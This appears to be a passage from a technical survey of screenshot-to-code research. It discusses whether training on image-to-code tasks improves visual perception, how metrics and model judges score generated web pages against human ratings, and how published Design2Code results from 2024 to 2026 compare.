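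Training on web pages also helped later multimodal models. *Harnessing Webpage UIs for Text-Rich Visual Understanding* (2024) reports gains on tests of OCR, documents and charts after training on a large collection of tasks built from web pages. One model also improved by 4.0% at locating objects in general images from a description. The collection mixes many kinds of task, so the gains can't be credited to parsing in particular. *Web2Code* (2024) found that training on both page-writing exercises and questions about web pages improved both skills, but it tested them only on web pages, so the results don't measure transfer.

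### Does writing code teach more than reading?

Pix2Struct's outline contains no code that a browser could render into the original page. Several later experiments provide evidence on whether a model gains something extra from writing such code.

*MatCha* (Liu, Piccinno et al., 2022) continued Pix2Struct's pretraining with math problems and with charts from which the model had to recover either the data table or the plotting code. The ChartQA score rose from 56.0 to 64.2, while another 50,000 steps of Pix2Struct's original pretraining task raised it only to 57.0. The average score on the other eight tasks rose from 80.1 to 81.7, with gains on five and small losses on three.

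Most of this came from the data tables. A shorter run scored 63.0 on ChartQA. Leaving out both kinds of chart exercise lowered the score by 3.9 points, while leaving out only the plotting code lowered it by 1.1. The test put code at a slight disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues had collected it from public notebooks, where the snippet next to a chart often lacks the data, and had cut its share of the training mix to 4% because larger amounts made training unstable. They also ran each experiment only once.

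Later researchers avoided noisy pairs by rendering the code again. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MathCoder-VL*, had a model translate 3 million images, mostly mathematical figures, into drawing code, then ran the code and paired it with the picture it produced. If the code drew a triangle with the wrong angle, the pair was still correct, because the new picture showed that same triangle. Repeating this process and translating some of the code into Python produced 8.6 million pairs.

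Wang and colleagues then trained a multimodal model with 2 billion parameters to write the code. They froze its language model and updated only the part that processes images and its connection to the language model, so any benefit had to come from how the model represents pictures. Afterwards they trained the whole model on 2 million math problems and compared it with a copy trained without the image-to-code stage.

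On a set of geometry problems, accuracy was 64.4% with the stage and 45.7% without it. MathVerse presents similar problems in versions that put more or less of the information in the picture. The gain there was 4.2 points when the text held most of the information and 11.0 points, from 15.9% to 26.9%, when everything was in the picture. Better perception would produce this pattern. On a broader set of competition problems, the gain was only 1.7 points. Code may not have caused these gains, since the model trained without the stage also saw millions fewer figures.

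*CodePercept* (Guan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, includes the missing control. It measures perception by having the model under test describe a figure from a math or science problem in words. A second model, which never sees the figure, then solves the problem from that description. The second model stays the same throughout, so a higher score should mean a better description.

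They built about a million triplets of an image, its code and a caption. For the captions, a model first described the image, and then a language model corrected the description using the code and a log of what the code had drawn. The supplement to *CodePercept* shows why this is useful: for a grid crossed by red arrows, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 68 arrows where the code drew 63. Guan and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on different parts of this material and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks:

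| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.36% |
| Ordinary captions | 60.78% |
| Captions corrected against the code | 62.75% |
| Corrected captions, plus writing the code from the image | 63.32% |

The largest gain, 1.97 points, came from using code to check the captions. Writing code from images added 0.57 points, about a fifth of the total gain, with scores rising on three benchmarks and falling on three others. Code helped here mainly as an accurate record of what is in a picture.

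The same model improved far more at redrawing figures. Guan and colleagues had also built a benchmark of 1,000 figures for which a model must write Python code that reproduces the image. The 8-billion-parameter model's combined score for the picture and the code rose from 28.41 to 45.66, a gain of 17 points, compared with the 3 points it gained through its descriptions. The two scales are not equivalent, but someone who saw only the redrawing score would probably have overestimated how much the model's perception had improved, because part of the gain must come from practice in writing plotting code.

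All of these experiments after MatCha used mathematical or scientific figures. Geometry depends on exact angles and intersections, which drawing code specifies explicitly, while a web page is mostly text in boxes. So training on HTML may well help a model with charts or diagrams to a different degree.

### Higher scores without better vision

Image-to-code scores can also improve solely because a model gets better at coding. *VisCodex* (2025) merged a coding model into the language part of a multimodal model and left the vision part unchanged. The merged model did significantly better on tasks that require code from images.

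*Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) gave GLM-5.2, a text-only model, external visual tools that inspected images for it. With these tools, GLM-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.8, a multimodal model working without them, on all three image-to-code tasks. The complete system does perceive the images, so its scores do not measure the language model's own visual ability.

Zhao and colleagues argue that accepting many kinds of visual code does not show that a model uses shared skills across them, so they want researchers to measure transfer with tests held out of training.

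By that standard, the most ambitious recent claim is still open. *CodingDINO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning reusable visual representations by reconstructing images and videos through code. The model writes a program, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the rendered result matches the original. The name refers to DINO, an image model whose features other researchers reuse for many unrelated tasks. To test perception, Yu and colleagues had the trained model write its program in one pass, without seeing any rendering. It kept 85.4% of the quality it reached when it could look at its renderings and revise.

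Better first drafts could reflect better vision, better coding or both. On a benchmark of vector drawings, 65.0% of the original model's programs rendered, compared with 99.8% of the trained model's first drafts, so some of the gain comes from writing code that runs. All six benchmarks also test code generation from images or videos. To show that the representation is reusable in the way DINO's is, Yu and colleagues would need to test the model on charts, documents and photographs, as Lee and colleagues did with Pix2Struct.

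## How a generated page is scored, and whether people agree with the scores

All of these results depend on how researchers measure the similarity between a model's output and the original. For web pages, they compare the code, screenshots or elements of the two pages, or ask a model or a group of people to judge. These methods can give the same page very different scores, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

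### Comparing code as text

The simplest method treats both programs as strings of characters. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters that turns one string into the other. *UIBenchKit* (2026), a toolkit for comparing screenshot-to-code systems, converts it into a similarity:

```
similarity = 1 − distance / (length of one program + length of the other)
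```

The Plans page supports Si and colleagues' objection to text comparison. Its code is 375 characters long, so changing `120%` to `100%` leaves the similarity at 1 − 1/750 = 0.999. Renaming the class `card` to `subscription-card` throughout has no visible effect, but it takes 52 insertions and lowers the similarity to 0.94.

BLEU, the word-overlap score that Lee and colleagues used for Pix2Struct's outlines, has the same weakness. In *IW-Bench*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) attribute it partly to invisible elements. Some papers still report a text comparison alongside a comparison of the screenshots. *UIBenchKit* uses edit distance, and *MLLM-Based UI2Code Automation Guided by UI Layout Information* (2025) uses BLEU.

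### The five Design2Code measures

Si and colleagues published five measures with Design2Code, all of which compare rendered pages. Later work such as *UI2Code^N* (2025) still reports them.

CLIP similarity compares the screenshots as wholes. CLIP is an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. It turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. With u and v for the embeddings of the two screenshots, the usual formula is the cosine of the angle between them:

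```
CLIP similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

Si and colleagues paint over all text and resize each screenshot to a square before comparing the images with CLIP. Identical images score 1. Their version of CLIP reads images of 224 × 224 pixels in patches of 32 × 32.

The other four measures use blocks of text. Si and colleagues found open-source OCR tools too noisy for locating these blocks, so their program gives each piece of text in the HTML its own color, takes two extra screenshots and records where each color appears. It then pairs blocks on the reference page with blocks on the generated page so that their wording matches as closely as possible, and drops any pair whose text similarity is below 0.5. The program also tries merging neighboring blocks, because one page may split text that the other keeps in a single block.

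For a reference block r and the block g paired with it, the formulas are:

```
Block-Match = area of matched blocks / area of all blocks   (both pages together)
text        = 2 · shared characters / (length of r + length of g)
position    = 1 − max(|x_g − x_r|, |y_g − y_r|)
color       = 1 − ΔE / 100
```

x and y are the coordinates of a block's center, as fractions of the page's width and height. The text, position and color scores are averages over all matched pairs, while Block-Match is a single fraction for the whole page. An unmatched block lowers Block-Match whether the model left it out or added it.

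ΔE is the CIEDE2000 color difference, which approximates how different two colors look to people. *HueManity* (2025), a test of color perception in multimodal models, writes it out. Leaving out constants for viewing conditions, which usually equal 1, it is:

```
ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R_T · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) )
```

ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colorfulness and hue. The S terms adjust for how sensitive the eye is to each, and R_T corrects for an interaction between colorfulness and hue. Si and colleagues' paper gives no formula for turning ΔE into a similarity, so the line for color above follows *UI2App* (2026), which uses a variant of the same measures. Replacing black text with white gives a ΔE of 100 and a similarity of 0, while replacing it with dark gray (`#333333`) gives a ΔE of about 13 and a similarity of 0.87.

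### Scoring a copy of the Plans page

Suppose the Plans page shows only its title and the three plan names. The title's block has an area of 40 units, and each name's block has an area of 20. A model's copy has "Basics" instead of "Basic", leaves out "Pro" and adds the line "Contact us", with an area of 10. The Basic card is too low by 0.05 of the page height, and the Plus card by 0.10.

"Pro" and "Contact us" are the only blocks left over, so the program could in principle pair them. They share one character, the "o", which gives a text similarity of 2 · 1 / (3 + 10) = 0.15. This is below the limit of 0.5, so both stay unmatched. The matched pairs are the title, "Basic" with "Basics", and "Plus":

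```
Block-Match = (80 + 40 + 40) / (100 + 90) = 160/190 = 0.84
text        = (1 + 10/11 + 1) / 3                   = 0.97
position    = (1 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 3                 = 0.95
color       = (1 + 1 + 1) / 3                       = 1.00
```

*UI2App* averages its four measures into one score out of 100. This copy would score about 94 by those formulas, although one of the three plans is missing.

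### What the measures miss

The text, position and color scores cover only matched pairs, so a worse copy can score higher on them. If the model had written "Bronze" for "Basic", the two names would have a similarity of 0.18 and the program would drop the pair. The text score would rise from 0.97 to 1.00, while Block-Match would fall to 120/190 = 0.63. A copy that contains only the title scores 1.00 on text, position and color, but 0.57 on Block-Match. The three averages mean little unless Block-Match is high.

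The text score also weights all characters equally. With the prices restored, the page has seven blocks. A copy that reads "$8 a month" for "$9 a month" gets 9 of 10 characters right in one block, so its text score is 6.9/7 = 0.99, even though this would be the worst error on the page for a company selling subscriptions.

The narrowed Plus card, the error that pattern-completion bias produces, still scores 1.00 on all four block measures: Block-Match, text, position and color. The card's text is left-aligned, so it stays in place when the right edge moves. The scores would also stay at 1.00 if the card's background turned red, because the color measure compares only text color.

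The remaining metric, CLIP similarity, would probably barely change. Shrinking the 640 × 640 screenshot to 224 × 224 reduces the 80 pixels by which the card sticks out to 28, less than the width of one patch. CLIP similarity scores also fall within a narrow range. In one of *Web2Code*'s experiments, a model that reproduced almost nothing, with a Block-Match of 5.3 out of 100, still had a CLIP similarity of 73.2.

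*Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026) tests SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP, on pages that a model had revised in several rounds. The researchers inspected 40 pairs of consecutive versions with a clear change in quality. In 17 pairs, the score hardly moved or moved in the wrong direction.

A pixel-by-pixel comparison would barely register the narrowed card. If the card is about 100 pixels high, the missing strip covers 2% of the screenshot. Light gray differs from white by 17% of the brightness scale, so the mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel, would be about 0.3%. *Figma2Code* (2026) nevertheless uses this measure, citing an earlier study that found it correlated strongly with human preference. This is risky because, in Moran and colleagues' comparison, REMAUI did well on pixel error by pasting in pictures of buttons.

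Some benchmarks combine several signals. *1D-Bench* (2026) adds LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, and pairs text blocks by position and size as well as by wording. This should work better on pages that repeat the same words, such as those with a "Buy" button under every plan.

### Comparing DOM trees

Chen and colleagues score the code by comparing the two DOM trees instead of the two strings. They rate each element on its tag, text, attributes, style, JavaScript events and children, and count it as correct if the average of the six ratings exceeds 0.9.

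```
element accuracy = correct elements / elements in the original
layout accuracy  = longest common subsequence / elements in the original
```

To measure layout accuracy, a program walks through each tree and lists its elements in order. It then finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of elements that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. If a copy of the Plans page leaves out the Pro card with its name and price, 9 of the original's 12 elements remain in order, so the copy's layout accuracy is 0.75.

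Element accuracy would probably penalize the narrowed Plus card, because the copy's card would lack the class `wide`. But it also penalizes invisible differences. An element that fails one of the six aspects completely averages at most 5/6 = 0.83 and counts as wrong. A copy that puts the three plan names in large bold `<div>` elements instead of `<h2>` therefore gets all three wrong, even if it looks identical. Screen readers need the `<h2>` tag, so the penalty is reasonable, but only if the aim is good code rather than a faithful picture.

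Neither formula penalizes invented elements, because both divide by the number of elements in the original. The added "Contact us" line lowered Block-Match from 0.89 to 0.84, but it would not lower either of these scores.

A model's score depends heavily on the measure used. GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, reached an element accuracy of 14.5% on the real web pages in IW-Bench and a Block-Match of 85.8 out of 100 on those in Design2Code. The pages differ, but the strict threshold of 0.9 for element accuracy probably explains much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their survey that scores from different papers are rarely comparable.

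Chen and colleagues had 20 front-end professionals rate 100 generated pages, then compared the resulting ranking of five models with the ranking from their own measures. The correlation was 0.8, which they call strong, but its p-value was 0.104. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 8 of those agree with the human ranking at least this well, so a random order would do so about one time in 15.

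Lin and colleagues also score pages element by element, after pairing elements by their text. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.74 to 0.85 with those of three human experts.

### Models as judges

A multimodal model can look at both screenshots and score the page directly. *Web2Code* uses GPT-4V for this, prompting it for ten scores from 0 to 10 that cover layout, alignment, proportions, visual harmony, color scheme, overall style, fonts, wording, numbers and interface elements. These criteria cover some of the gaps described above, since proportions apply to the Plus card and numbers to a misread price. The judge may still miss such errors, because it may share the weaknesses of the models it is judging.

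The prompt asks for numbers without any explanation. *Web2Code* also reports the Design2Code measures for the same model at five stages, each with more training data. The judge's score is out of 10 and the others are out of 100:

| Training data | Judge | Block-Match | Text | Color | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General images only | 1.8 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 26.0 | 73.2 |
| Plus newly generated pages | 6.4 | 76.3 | 92.0 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
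| Plus questions about pages | 6.7 | 75.4 | 91.3 | 64.9 | 85.6 |
| Plus older page datasets, cleaned up | 7.8 | 77.1 | 94.8 | 64.4 | 86.3 |
| Plus older questions, cleaned up | 8.5 | 77.1 | 96.9 | 66.2 | 86.7 |

The model trained only on general images scores far below the others on every measure, but the measures diverge on the rest. Between the second row and the last, the judge's score rises by about a third, while Block-Match rises by less than one point. The judge's higher scores may reflect real improvements that the block measures don't capture, or they may be too high. We would need a comparison with human judgments to tell which.

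Model judges have since become common. *UI2Code^N* has OpenAI's o4-mini rate the similarity of each pair of screenshots from 0 to 100 and reports the share of pages rated above 80. This share is easy to read, but it treats a page rated 79 the same as a page rated 10.

Several papers report checks on such judges:

- *LongWebBench* (2026) had two judges from different companies score the same 100 pages by four models. The models' average scores correlated at 0.992. Two judges can make the same mistakes, though, so this does not show that either agrees with people.
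- *Video2Code* (2026), which builds pages from screen recordings, found that its automatic visual score was within 10 points of the human score in 70.2% of cases. The figure leaves out every case in which the person or the program judged the recorded action to have failed.
- *WebMMU* (2025) compared a judge with human raters on 100 pages generated from mockups. The rank correlation was 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment.

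The gap between 0.992 and 0.33 arises because averaging over many pages cancels out errors on single pages. Two raters can therefore rank models almost identically and still disagree about many individual pages. A judge can be reliable enough to compare models but not to decide whether a particular page is a faithful copy.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of model judges. It uses 654 pairs of web pages, each pair built by two models from the same written request, such as one for a book review page. Experts marked the better page in each pair or called it a tie. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, matched the experts 70.34% of the time, compared with 84.56% for people doing the same comparison and 42% for always giving the most common answer.

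Judges that scored one page at a time agreed with the experts about 8 points less often than judges that compared two pages side by side. The single-page judges did better with a checklist of yes-or-no requirements than with a five-point scale. *Web2Code*'s judge gives graded scores to one generated page at a time, although it can compare that page with the original.

The judges relied mostly on code. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 69.57% of the time when it saw only the code and 60.55% when it saw only the screenshots. The other four multimodal judges also scored between 59% and 62% on screenshots alone. Part of this gap would remain even if the judges read images perfectly, because a screenshot can't show whether a button works.

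Li and colleagues also reversed the order of the two pages. When the prompt gave GPT-4.1 no criteria, its verdict changed with the order in about 17% of pairs, nearly always in favor of the page it saw second. Instructions to ignore the order did not prevent this. The model judges were also too literal. In one case, the request called for a rating row labeled "Demonstration" and the page labeled it "Presentation". The human annotator accepted this as equivalent, as the instructions required, but the model judges rejected it.

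These results apply only partly to screenshot-to-code generation. A model judging a copy can compare it with the reference page and does not have to decide what makes a page good, which should make its task easier. The models tested as judges date from 2024 and 2025, so today's models may do better. Still, the test shows that researchers need to check a judge's accuracy against people, and that this accuracy can vary by 10 points or more with the format of the question.

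### What people thought of the generated pages

Si and colleagues carried out the best-known human evaluation of screenshot-to-code pages. They recruited 60 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and used 100 of the 484 test pages. Five people answered each question about each page, and the majority decided. The study asked three questions:

| Question | What the instructions emphasized | Result | Agreement (kappa) |
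|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two copies is closer to the original? | content first, then layout, then style | a ranking of models | 0.46 |
| Could the copy replace the original? | similar appearance, content and function; minor details matter less | yes for 49% of pages | 0.32 |
| Which is better, the original or the copy? | readability, layout, style | the copy for 64% of pages | 0.26 |

The 49% and 64% figures are for pages that GPT-4V wrote and then revised. Fleiss' kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If the two answers to the last question were equally common, a kappa of 0.26 would mean that two annotators gave the same answer about 63% of the time. The annotators therefore disagreed often, which the majority votes don't show.

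The 64% is the most surprising figure, and Si and colleagues suggest that the model knows modern design principles and improves pages as it copies them. But the result is a poor measure of fidelity, because the annotators did not know which page was the original. If a model had copied every page perfectly, they could only have guessed, and the result would have been about 50%, so a model has to depart from the original to score higher.

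On the Plans page, an annotator might well prefer a copy with three cards of equal width, because it looks tidier. The model would then gain a vote because of pattern-completion bias.

The originals were also at a disadvantage because the annotators compared the copies with reduced versions of them. To make the pages self-contained, Si and colleagues had removed scripts and external files and replaced every image with a placeholder.

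The 49% figure comes closer to measuring fidelity, but its standard is loose. Annotators were told to answer yes if the two pages looked "roughly similar", had similar content and could serve the same functions. A page with a narrower Plus card would probably pass, and so would one with a misread price, unless the annotator compared the digits.

### Predicting preferences from the measures

Only the comparison of two copies with the original asks directly which is more faithful. For this comparison, each of the other methods competed against one baseline, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision with direct prompting. Si and colleagues then tested whether their five measures could predict the annotators' choices. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

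```
P(copy 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
z = constant + w_1 · d_1 + w_2 · d_2 + … + w_5 · d_5
```

Each d is the difference between the two copies on one measure, after rescaling so that the weights are comparable. Si and colleagues fitted the weights on half of the 100 pages and tested them on the other half, leaving out ties. These are the weights:

| Measure | Weight | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.76 | below 0.001 |
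| Block-Match | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.49 | below 0.001 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Text | −0.35 | 0.021 |

The regression predicted the winner correctly in 79.9% of the test comparisons. Ten methods and 100 pages make 1,000 comparisons, and the published rates imply that the tested method lost to the baseline in about 221 of them. Si and colleagues appear to have used 870 comparisons that had a winner, 435 in each half. The tested method would then have won about 75% of those, so always picking it over the baseline, without looking at any page, would have been nearly as accurate as the regression.

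Like the model judges' scores, the measures matched human judgments far more closely on averages for whole methods than on single pages. Si and colleagues dropped the text measure, refitted the regression and used it to simulate a win rate for each method on all 484 pages. The simulated rates correlated with the human ones at 0.975.

### Do people overlook detail?

The negative weight on text means that, with the other four measures equal, annotators tended to prefer the copy whose wording was less accurate. Si and colleagues argue that people look at the overall effect of a page, such as its layout, colors and whether the content is there, and pay less attention to the exact wording. They therefore don't blame the measures for the disagreement, and they write that human judgment "should not be blindly trusted as the oracle".

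Annotators ranked WebSight VLM-8B slightly above Design2Code-18B, another model trained on synthetic pages. WebSight VLM-8B won or tied against the baseline on 65 pages, and Design2Code-18B on 63. WebSight VLM-8B was better at color and overall layout, but it tended to invent text, so its Block-Match was 55.9, against 78.5 for Design2Code-18B.

The regression supports the reply less than it first appears to, because text and Block-Match overlap. When Si and colleagues removed the text measure, the weight on Block-Match fell from 0.74 to 0.62, while none of the other weights moved by more than 0.03. A regression can give one of two overlapping measures a negative weight to correct the other. The way the text score is calculated may also contribute to a negative weight. Writing "Bronze" for "Basic" removes the pair from the average and raises the score, so a higher text score doesn't always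 mean better text.

The instructions told annotators to check the text first, but to look mainly for missing or extra content and to focus on major discrepancies. Annotators who followed them would have noticed a missing "Pro" and passed over "Basics". The study therefore can't show whether people missed small errors or saw them and ignored them as instructed.

Other evidence suggests that people react to small errors if they are visible. In *DOne* (2026), 20 developers and designers rated copies of 50 real pages. One earlier method had reasonable CLIP similarity but very low ratings, which *DOne* attributes to local visual flaws that people penalize heavily but that barely affect CLIP similarity. People may therefore be strict about misplaced or broken elements but lenient about a wrong letter. A study could test this by planting errors of known size in otherwise perfect copies, such as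 "$8" for "$9" or a card of the wrong width, and asking people to find them.

How much detail people take into account also depends on what the researchers ask them to check. For *WebDevJudge*, Li and colleagues first had two experts compare 100 pairs of pages without a checklist. The experts agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs and with the original users' preferences on only 53%. With a checklist of specific requirements, agreement between annotators rose to 92% on a sample of 50 pairs. Si and colleagues' annotators had an order of priorities but no checklist for each page. A checklist for the Plans page could have included the price of every plan and the width of the Plus card.

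## Scores on real static pages from 2024 to 2026

Researchers have compared models on Design2Code's real web pages since 2024. Published Design2Code scores use several scoring methods, so two scores may not be comparable, even for the same model.

### The test pages

Si and colleagues started from every link in the validation set of C4, the corpus that also supplied the URLs for Pix2Struct's training pages. They merged each page's CSS into its HTML, producing 127,900 files. A program dropped duplicates, overlong pages and pages with only text or only images, leaving about 14,000. They then removed links to external files and replaced pictures and videos with placeholders. Two of the researchers checked the pages by hand for formatting errors and sensitive content, and kept 484.

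Company sites, blogs and personal homepages were the most common kinds in a sample of 120 of these pages. The code averages 31,216 tokens per page, counted with an older OpenAI model's tokenizer. A model can often reproduce the screenshot with much less code, but long pages still require long outputs.

*UI2Code^N* points out that cleaning the pages by removing dependencies and replacing images also makes them simpler than the pages developers work with in practice.

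Si and colleagues then found that the total number of tags was a strong indicator of a page's difficulty, and that pages in languages other than English were usually harder. They used the same filtering process to build a second set of 80 pages, Design2Code-HARD. In this set, 26% of the pages have more than 500 tags, and 19% contain text in languages other than English. Pages in the main set have an average of 158 tags.

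### The scores of 2024

These are some of the results for direct prompting, on the measures described in the previous section:

| Pages | Model | Block-Match | Text | Position | Color | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | GPT-4o | 93.0 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Main set | Claude 3 Opus | 90.2 | 97.5 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 87.0 |
| Main set | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 84.4 |
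| HARD | GPT-4o | 56.6 | 89.8 | 78.6 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| HARD | Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 | 88.7 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 85.8 |
| HARD | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.3 | 95.4 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 87.5 |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 36 points lower on Block-Match on the HARD pages but only 2 to 8 points lower on the other measures. It reproduced far fewer blocks, but handled those about as well as before. It may have lost text when the system shrank a long screenshot, or it may have abbreviated its answer, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

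The models also ranked differently on the HARD pages. GPT-4o, which led on the main set, scored slightly below Claude 3 Opus and below its own smaller version, GPT-4o mini, which reached 57.7. A three-point lead on the main set therefore did little to predict which model would handle long pages better.

### Five numbers for one model

Sun, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PrismaCoder*, trained two open models to write many kinds of visual code and compared them with older and newer commercial systems, including GPT-4o. Together with the two papers already mentioned, this gives five numbers for GPT-4o on Design2Code:

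| Source | What the number is | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Block-Match | 93.0 |
| Si and colleagues | average of the five measures | 90.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | average of the five measures | 88.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | score from a model judge | 58.5 |
| *UI2Code^N* | share of pages that a model judge rates above 80 | 35.3 |

OpenAI updated GPT-4o over time, which may account for some of the two-point gap between the averages. The rest of the spread comes from the scoring. Block-Match measures whether the text is there, while a judge also considers spacing, fonts and backgrounds.

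The share in the last row also magnifies differences between models, because it depends on how many pages fall just above or just below the cutoff. Suppose a judge's ratings of one model's pages follow a bell curve with an average of 76 and a standard deviation of 10. About 34% of the pages then reach 80. If a better model averages 84 with the same standard deviation, about 66% do. An 8-point gain in the average rating becomes a gain of about 31 percentage points in the share.

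*UI2Code^N* reports similar Block-Match scores for GPT-5 (89.1) and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B (86.6). Their pass rates from the judge are much further apart, at 89.7 for GPT-5 and 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Scores on the same measure can differ between papers. GPT-5's Block-Match of 89.1 is lower than the 93.0 that Si and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, and its CLIP similarity is lower by almost 9 points. Differences in how the two groups rendered and processed the pages are a more plausible explanation than GPT-5 being the worse model, which is very unlikely because it beats GPT-4o by 54 points on the judge's pass rate.

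Smaller choices matter as well:

- **Length of the answer.** *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, limits each answer to 8,192 tokens. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* allows 32,768, which gives a model far more room on a long page.
- **Failures.** Z.ai leaves out samples that fail through generation or connection errors, provided that at least 95% succeed. *AesCode* (2026) gives zero to any page that does not render. These rules cover somewhat different failures, but the effect can be large. A model that passes 414 of 460 pages scores 90.0% if the other 24 don't count and 85.5% if they count as failures.

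*AesCode* reruns every system through the same decoding, rendering and scoring steps, so its scores are comparable with each other but not with those in other papers.

### What the laboratories report now

*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), Z.ai's report on the multimodal model of that name, gives the model 94.8 on Design2Code, the highest published score. It gives 91.3 to Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and 77.3 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluation section does not state how Z.ai calculated these scores.

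These scores are almost certainly pass rates. For its earlier report, Z.ai used direct prompting and counted the pages that o4-mini rated 80 or more. *UI2Code^N*, co-written by Z.ai researchers, repeats that report's scores of 64.7 for GLM-4.1V and 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so the method seems to be standard at the company.

The scores also fit the main set of 484 pages, where 459 pages make 94.8%, 442 make 91.3% and 374 make 77.3%. Only about half of all percentages with one decimal place correspond to a whole number of 484 pages, so three random ones would all do so about one time in nine. No whole number of the 80 HARD pages gives 94.8% or 77.3%, which suggests the scores come from the main set.

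*UI2Code^N* reports that its own model scores 88.6 on Design2Code and, in a comparison with multi-step systems, 88.6 on Design2Code-HARD. The second figure is probably the main-set score under the wrong name, unless it is an average over several runs. A single run on the 80 HARD pages could score 87.5% (70 pages) or 88.8% (71 pages), but not 88.6%. On the main set's 484 pages, a score of 88.6% is possible (429 pages).

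Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 points below GLM-5V-Turbo on Design2Code, but it scored highest of the three models on the other two visual coding tests in Z.ai's comparison. It scored 98.8 against GLM-5V-Turbo's 93.8 on Flame-VLM-Code, and 43.5 against 31.0 on a test of building whole websites. The Design2Code gap may have more to do with how Z.ai trained its own model than with a weakness in Claude. *GLM-5V-Turbo* states that the training included screenshot-to-code tasks with a method from *UI2Code^N*. The model writes several versions of a page, a model judge compares the rendered versions with the target in pairs, and the versions that win more comparisons earn a higher reward. GLM-5V-Turbo was therefore trained on the test's task with a reward much like the test's score.

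Sun and colleagues compared models more recently, in October 2026, on Design2Code and the test pages of WebCode2M, the collection of screenshots and code from Common Crawl. In this table, Qwen3.5-9B is an open model with 9 billion parameters, and PrismaCoder-9B is the same model after they trained it further.

| Model | Design2Code, average of five measures | Design2Code, judge | WebCode2M, judge |
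|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 58.5 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.2 | 70.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.6 | 53.1 | 51.7 |
| PrismaCoder-9B | 91.5 | 70.5 | 69.7 |

The best commercial model in the table was released about two years after GPT-4o but scores only 4 points higher on the average of the five measures. The two published averages for GPT-4o itself differ by half that much. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2 here, the same as the average calculated from Si and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, so comparing these two figures would suggest no improvement since 2024. The judge's scores show a clearer advance of about 12 points.

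Results on the two sets of pages are very similar. This suggests the findings are consistent, but it adds little independent evidence because both sets were crawled from the public web and heavily cleaned. *UI2Code^N* criticizes WebCode2M in particular for removing so much that its pages became too simple.

The table omits the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released by June 2026. It therefore probably understates what current models can do.

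### What specialized training adds

A model can also score well because its developers trained it for this task. The first clear case was WebSight, a set of millions of synthetic pages paired with their code. Its makers used it to train Idefics2-8B, a general multimodal model with 8 billion parameters, and called the result WebSight VLM-8B. Si and colleagues tested both versions:

| Model | Block-Match | Text | Position | Color | CLIP |
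|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2-8B | 46.7 | 80.3 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 81.7 |
| WebSight VLM-8B | 55.9 | 86.6 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 84.4 |

Training raised the Block-Match score by 9 points and the position score by 21. The 8-billion-parameter model still reproduced far less of the text than Google's commercial Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, but it placed and colored what it did reproduce more accurately. Human annotators nevertheless rated the two about level, so the smaller model had caught up at making pages that look right, but not at reproducing their text.

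Later specialist models went further. *UI2Code^N* reports the pass rate of a 9-billion-parameter model after each stage of training. The rate rose from 9.0% at the start to 53.3% after further pretraining on pairs of pages and code, 79.3% after training on worked examples, and 88.6% after reinforcement learning, one point below GPT-5. There is no sign that the model reached this score by the crudest shortcut, placing every element at fixed coordinates. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the share of such elements, from 0.7% to 0.5%.

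Sun and colleagues' specialist model, PrismaCoder-9B, beats Claude Opus 4.6 on all three columns of the table above but scores lower on two other benchmarks they tested. On ArtifactsBench, where models build interactive programs from a written request, it scores 45.3 against Claude's 62.5. On PandasPlotBench, where models draw charts from written instructions, it scores 77.9 against Claude's 95.0 for fulfilling the task.

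Training raised the original model's score from the Design2Code judge by 17 points but its ArtifactsBench score by only 4, even though the 2 million training examples included 163,000 written requests for demos and similar programs. Screenshot-to-code generation seems to benefit unusually strongly from training.

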